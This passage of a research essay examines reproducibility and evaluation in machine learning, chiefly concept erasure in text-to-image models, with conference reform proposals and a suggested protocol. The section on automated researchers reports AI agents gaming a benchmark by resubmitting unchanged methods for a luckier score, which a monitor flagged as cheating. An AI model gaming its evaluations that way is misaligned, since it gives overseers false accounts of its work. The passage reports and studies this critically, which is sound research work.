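A baseline with the reported strength of 95.5 per cent can still recover little of a new model's gain over earlier methods. If the trivial rule scores 50, the best earlier method 88 and the new deep model 90, a baseline that scores 88.2 has a strength of 95.5 per cent but recovers only a tenth of that gain. The mean strength was lower, at 85.7 per cent, and would be 79.6 per cent if the 23 attempts without a valid score counted as zero. Ellington and colleagues acknowledge that the task instructions often included the published score and that they did not rerun the deep models. Not all the baselines were especially simple,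 since 47 of the 157 working scripts used a neural network library.

Authors or reviewers could still run this check with little effort before publication. They would need to adapt it for concept erasure, because the study covered only prediction tasks and erasure has no single trivial rule. The unmodified model preserves everything but erases nothing, while a model that draws only noise erases everything and preserves nothing. But the comparison of STEREO with gradient ascent showed that the field needs such checks.

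### What conferences could require or reward

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) addresses papers that call an advanced general-purpose model safe enough to release. Such papers often withhold the prompts, scoring rules and model versions a reader would need to check the claim. The paper proposes a rule tying the strength of such a claim to what the researchers share.

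| Tier | Who can see the evidence | What the paper may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Full empirical support |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | Strong but qualified support |
| Restricted | Nobody outside; the paper explains why | Context only, not that a model is safe to release |

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose starting with five questions on the authors' checklist. Most authors could answer them in minutes, but those whose claims rest on confidential evidence might need several hours. In the second year, a panel of five to seven people would review that evidence for at most five papers per conference, which would require secure facilities. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that few people are qualified to serve and that some have ties to the companies concerned, so they propose fixed terms and strict conflict-of-interest rules.

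The evidence that the tiers would work comes from precedents. One of these, NeurIPS's 2019 reproducibility checklist, is weaker evidence than it seems, because Coakley and colleagues found that code and data sharing was already rising before conferences introduced checklists. The tiers would also do little for concept erasure, where most papers make no claim about a frontier model and many release code. The problem with these papers is what they compare, which the tiers don't regulate.

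Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) propose a more direct remedy in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*. Conferences would review critiques of published work, link them to the original papers and let the original authors respond. In one of their examples, a researcher found that a new training algorithm had beaten a badly tuned rival, but posted this only on Twitter because a paper about it would have earned no credit. They chose the name "refutations and critiques" because the conclusion drawn from a reproducible result can still be wrong.

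Their evidence is mostly such anecdotes, some from their own disputes, and they say that peer-reviewed evidence is scarce. They also concede that refutations can be wrong, and cite one whose authors had to revise their claims after finding errors in their own experiments. Another weakness is that the proposed criteria would have reviewers reject a submission that only challenges attribution, so a paper showing that a "new" erasure method is an old one renamed might not qualify.

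No major machine-learning conference seems to have created a track under that name, and the tiers still seem to be only a proposal. NeurIPS has come closest to creating such a track. For 2026 it made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018, an official track. The announcement, *MLRC 2026*, describes a careful failure to reproduce a result as a genuine contribution. But the *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the track as an experiment. The journal TMLR must accept each paper first, and the papers do not join the NeurIPS proceedings. The call also covers only work published since 2025, which rules out reproductions of ESD, UCE, MACE and RECE, the baselines that most need them.

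The main NeurIPS track now also has a "Negative Results" category, although NeurIPS (2026) sets a high bar for originality there. In software engineering, ICPC's *Call for Papers* for 2027 goes further by inviting both replications and accounts of the failed attempts that came before a published solution.

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) proposes that an independent system link each reported number to the computation that produced it, in a record that authors cannot alter. Such a record could have exposed the copied scores in concept erasure tables, including the row that ended up under the wrong headings. It would not expose a badly tuned baseline, because its scores would still come from a real run.

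*Reproducibility* recommends preregistration, which means publishing the planned experiments before running them. This would stop a team from choosing its baselines after seeing the scores. According to the paper, researchers who have tried preregistration report more stress and longer projects but would still recommend it.

### When software invents the methods

All these remedies assume that people can check methods about as fast as others produce them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Their agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, produced 1,601 methods intended to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the team paid human researchers $150 an hour.

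On all ten problems, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The best agent methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems the researchers worked on. That comparison favors the agents, as the paper acknowledges, because the researchers could not revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good, the highest-scoring one would beat the average by about 2.6 standard deviations by chance.

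Some agents exploited that kind of luck on purpose. The team's monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, and in 26 of those 39 the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a higher score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Human researchers can do the same thing, and usually nobody reads their logs.

The number of methods also overstates the number of ideas. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In two further runs, the team accepted only methods that an automated judge rated as novel enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. In a later audit, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

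A benchmark is no longer an independent test once agents optimise against it or researchers use it to choose a method. In one study, agents' gains from optimising a single benchmark did not carry over to others, so the main experiments used three to five benchmarks per problem and kept another hidden. The team then used the hidden benchmark to choose which method to study further, so it needed a separate test, a simulated conversation audit, to evaluate that method.

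Software can take over part of the checking. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (2026), agents tried to reproduce 111 computational physics papers and raised 88 substantive criticisms. They found 85 of these only after running a calculation, which suggests that a reviewer who only reads a paper can miss a lot. But automated checks also raise many false alarms. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) audited 133 results from 36 papers. Of the 85 checks that failed, 68 needed no action from the authors, while three of the 48 that succeeded did, so people still had to decide which results needed action.

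Checking can probably keep pace with claims that are numbers from a specified test, but is less likely to keep pace with judgements about whether the test measures the right thing. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that training AI systems to win human approval leaves mainly the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. Studies by copies of one model may also share the same mistakes, so their agreement counts for less than agreement between independent teams. This argument has not been tested by measurement, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner reply that fixed benchmarks avoid the need for such judgement. However, somebody still has to judge which benchmarks to use, because an agent told only to lower NudeNet's count could succeed by making a model that draws noise.

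### Fixed tests and new questions

Researchers can overfit to any fixed test. If everyone overfits equally, the rankings may barely change, as in the experiment by Fregonara and colleagues, but absolute scores would still be too high and a method could fail outside the test. Organisers can limit overfitting by hiding some prompts and replacing them every year, but they would then have to rerun the main methods to keep old and new results comparable.

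Standardisation can also keep a field from changing its view of what matters. A standard written for concept erasure in early 2023 would probably have covered erasure and preservation but not recovery, and papers that raised recovery might have looked incomplete. NeurIPS's new "Concept & Feasibility" category offers a way round this because it is for original ideas that a single paper cannot fully validate. NeurIPS gives the example of a 2017 paper on a new kind of network that reported promising results on simple images. A concept erasure paper that asks a new question could likewise skip the standard comparison, as long as it didn't claim to beat other methods.

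### A protocol for one concept erasure paper

Suppose a team wants to claim that its new method for erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4 improves on earlier methods. The following practices would make the claim checkable, though the exact numbers are suggestions.

| Item | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Rivals | Rerun gradient ascent, ESD, UCE, RECE, MACE and the nearest earlier method, and include the unmodified model |
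| Tuning | Ten settings per method, each tried on 1,000 images from prompts outside the test |
| Seeds | Five, each with the same 1,000 test prompts |
| Detectors | Two for nudity, both checked against human labels |
| Preservation | 5,000 images of everyday scenes and of things close to the target |
| Recovery | 2,000 images under an attack that fits the intended use |
| Novelty | A statement of the difference from the nearest method, and a test of that difference |

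A fixed core of baselines (ESD, UCE, RECE, MACE and gradient ascent) would give any two papers at least five methods in common. ESD and UCE connect new results to most earlier ones, RECE is fast and strong, and MACE appears in all five benchmark collections. Gradient ascent shows whether a complicated method is worth the added complexity. Each team should rerun all five, because copied scores may come from a different detector or set of prompts. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026), for example, takes its baseline scores from an earlier evaluation and tries to match that evaluation's set-up. The core would have to change for Flux, but *Differential Vector Erasure* has already adapted ESD, UCE, MACE and several other methods to it.

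*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) runs competing methods at standard settings but reports results for several settings of its own method. Readers can't tell whether this affected its ranking. Testing ten settings of every method would remove the doubt. For each method, the team would pick the setting that erases most while keeping preservation above a minimum fixed in advance. Without that minimum, a team could pick a setting with strong erasure for its own method and one with weak erasure for a competing method.

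If two methods both leave nudity in about 10 per cent of images, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference between them is about 2.6 percentage points with 1,000 independent images and 1.2 with 5,000. Even 5,000 images would be too few to confirm a half-point lead like CeFlune's over STEREO. Where training involves chance, researchers should train a separate edited model for each random seed. Otherwise, they would measure the variation from image generation but not from training.

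*Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses both NudeNet and Q16. Using two detectors is better than using one, but Q16 is too broad to confirm a result about nudity alone. A vision-language model asked specifically about nudity would be a better second detector. The paper should give the version, threshold and list of body parts for each detector.

People should then label some flagged and some unflagged images from every method, without knowing which method made them. The true rate of nudity is roughly

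*f* · *p* + (1 − *f*) · *m*

where *f* is the share of images that the detector flags, *p* is the share of flagged images in which people confirm nudity, and *m* is the share of unflagged images in which they find some. Suppose the detector flags 8 per cent of method A's images and 6 per cent of B's, and misses nudity in 1 per cent of the rest for both. If people confirm 60 per cent of A's flags and 90 per cent of B's, the true rates are 5.7 per cent for A and 6.3 for B. The detector alone would have ranked them the wrong way round.

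Half of the images used to test preservation should show close neighbours of the erased concept, such as people in swimwear when the concept is nudity, because methods score about the same on everyday captions. *HyperErase* (2026) sets a useful example by scoring erased and untouched artists' styles with the same classifier, which makes the trade-off between erasure and preservation easy to see.

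Tests of whether an erased concept can be recovered should use attacks that match the threat model. For a text-only service, that means adversarial prompts. If the team will release the weights, the tests should also include retraining on unrelated pictures. Every method should face the same number of attempts, with the attack tuned separately for each, since an attack designed for ESD might fail against a new method only because it wasn't tuned for it.

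To show what is new, a team should write its method and the nearest earlier one in the same notation and state the difference in one sentence, which reviewers could check in minutes. It should then add only that difference to the earlier method and run the result. Under this practice, Team B would have had to write "Team A's method with another anchor" and report a gain of one image in 100.

Computing time matters most to small groups, for whom a long list of required baselines could be a barrier. This protocol needs about 166,000 images for one concept, somewhat fewer than the roughly 210,000 that Sun and colleagues used in their study. At the speed they reported for ActErase, generating the 166,000 images would take about 37 hours on one graphics card. Training would take additional time. AdvUnlearn is not in the core because training it at ten settings, at nearly 22 hours each, would take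 about nine days. If the first team to run the core published its tuned models, later teams could skip most of the training and tuning.
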